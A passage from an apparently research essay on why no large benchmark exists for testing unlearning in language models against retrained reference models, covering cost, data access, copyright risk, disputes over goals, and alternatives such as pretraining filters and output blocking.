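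Each shared run is an exact reference for one kind of test, removing that run's whole batch of 500 requests from the original model. The 16 runs therefore provide 16 such tests, each removing about 2 billion tokens, 600 times the largest forget set in MUSE. Ten passes over such a batch and an equal amount of retain text would take about 8% of the computing used for pretraining, or 3,000 A100 hours. Many university groups could run only a few attempts, so most entries would probably address single requests.

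### What has kept anyone from building it

Researchers often say they use substitutes because they cannot access the training data. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), a study of outdated programming knowledge, notes that a modern model's original corpus is often unavailable or only partly disclosed. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu and colleagues write that they could not retrain for this reason, so they fine-tuned models on invented data. RWKU was designed without either the forget or the retain corpus, a setting that *Confess What You Know* calls "data-blind".

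This obstacle is real for anyone who wants to test a commercial model, but it does not explain why nobody has built a benchmark on an open one. Krishnan and colleagues chose OLMo because it performed well enough for damage from unlearning to show and because they could count facts in its training data. The Pile, Dolma and DCLM are all available for such counts.

Cost is the other documented cause of the gap. Thaker and colleagues write that comparison with a retrained model is typically infeasible for language models, even where the data is available, because retraining takes so much computing. Wei and colleagues say they chose Hubble's model and corpus sizes with academic budgets in mind, yet they still needed a grant from a US national research programme, support from Nvidia and more than 100 terabytes of donated storage. Most university groups could not pay for the shared-runs design,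 but a national programme or a company could, so cost explains the gap only as long as no such funder considers the benchmark worth building.

Legal risk probably matters too, although the evidence is less direct. A benchmark has to keep and distribute the text that someone might want removed. In August 2023, the site hosting Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that formed part of the Pile, took it down after a complaint from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. A benchmark that depended on those books would have lost part of its forget set, and anyone without a copy would have been unable to train another reference model.

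The designers of existing tests have avoided the most sensitive text or restricted access to it. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2025 that US law had not settled whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. They planted passages from openly available books and Wikipedia to stand in for copyrighted books and news. Researchers have to register before they can download WMDP's biosecurity papers, and O'Brien's team withheld its filtered documents. These decisions are documented, but the claim that fear of legal action has stopped anyone from building a larger benchmark is an inference.

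The benchmark's builders could reduce their risk by publishing only web addresses and document numbers and leaving the text in an existing corpus, but they would then depend on whoever hosts it. Requests about people need more care, since a public list of private individuals to be forgotten would draw attention to them. The builders could use public figures and volunteers instead, though the benchmark would include fewer of the obscure people for whom the right to erasure matters most.

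The last obstacle is disagreement about the goal of unlearning. Yoon and colleagues want every unlearning claim judged against a retrained model or a clearly stated proxy, a standard that Qiu, Tan and colleagues reject for language models. In their survey, Xu and colleagues add that many requests concern facts or abilities that nobody can trace to particular training records. They also note that a deployed system may keep the same information in search indexes, caches and the memory of AI agents, which a test of the model alone would not cover. It is a plausible guess that this well-documented disagreement discourages funders, because any expensive set of reference models would serve only some of the field's definitions.

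### The case against building one

Some evidence suggests that small tests might be enough. Di Gennaro and colleagues found regular trends across the Qwen2.5 models: larger models kept more of their other knowledge after the same removal. Methods also worked nearly as well with small subsets of the WMDP and MUSE forget sets as with the full sets. If results follow such trends, researchers could test a method on small models and short forget sets and extrapolate to larger ones.

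Other results make this risky. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) used the 28,600 facts in its DUAL benchmark and found that pretrained and fine-tuned models responded differently to unlearning, so a trend measured on TOFU may not describe web data. In CleanSlate, the same search and method removed over 40 times as large a share of the requested windows from the bigger Olmo model as from the smaller one. Jha and colleagues tested only two Olmo sizes, but a difference this large gives little support to a smooth curve across model sizes.

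Some measurements also become less reliable as models grow. Krishnan and colleagues found that different measures of unlearning disagreed more on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the advantage of filtering over RMU grew with model size, so testing only small models would have understated it.

These studies all vary the size or type of the model. None compares small and large removals of natural pretraining data against a reference, so nobody can know yet whether small tests predict large ones. The 1-billion-parameter half of the proposed benchmark could answer much of this question for about $160,000, including the original model. If methods ranked the same way there as on TOFU and MUSE, the case for the larger runs would be much weaker. Even results from the 8-billion-parameter models might not predict results at commercial scale, because companies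 train on at least 30 times as much text.

Another objection is that developers should filter their data before training, which would leave nothing to unlearn. This argument is strong when developers know in advance which data people object to. The opt-out study suggests that a model loses little general knowledge when developers respect site owners' wishes, and the Deep Ignorance models resisted far more retraining than earlier safeguards did.

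Even when developers filter training data, people will ask for removal after a model is finished, and developers will have to check whether the filter worked. *DETER* (November 2026) argues that a model can learn an unwanted subject from the remaining text even after sophisticated filtering. It tested filtering combined with active suppression of the subject throughout pretraining. At every model size, this combination more than doubled the paper's measure of resistance to later fine-tuning on the subject, compared with both filtering alone and RMU. The proposed benchmark could also test filters by giving a developer the removal request before training and comparing the resulting model with the references.

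A company that only wants to stop certain outputs may not need the benchmark, because it can block them and test its filter directly by trying to get the blocked text out, without a retrained model. Thaker and colleagues showed how well a simple name filter does on TOFU, and *ICCU* (2026) uses similar filters as baselines for a stream of removal requests. One baseline puts the names of all the authors to be forgotten into a prompt and asks a language model whether each question concerns any of them. The prompt grows with every request, and at four tokens per name, 100,000 people would add 400,000 tokens to every question. A conventional index of names would need much less computation, but it would miss questions that describe a person without naming them.

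O'Brien and colleagues write that blocking answers is plausibly effective only where users must reach the model through interfaces that the developer monitors. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter. Blocking an answer also does not remove the influence of anyone's data.
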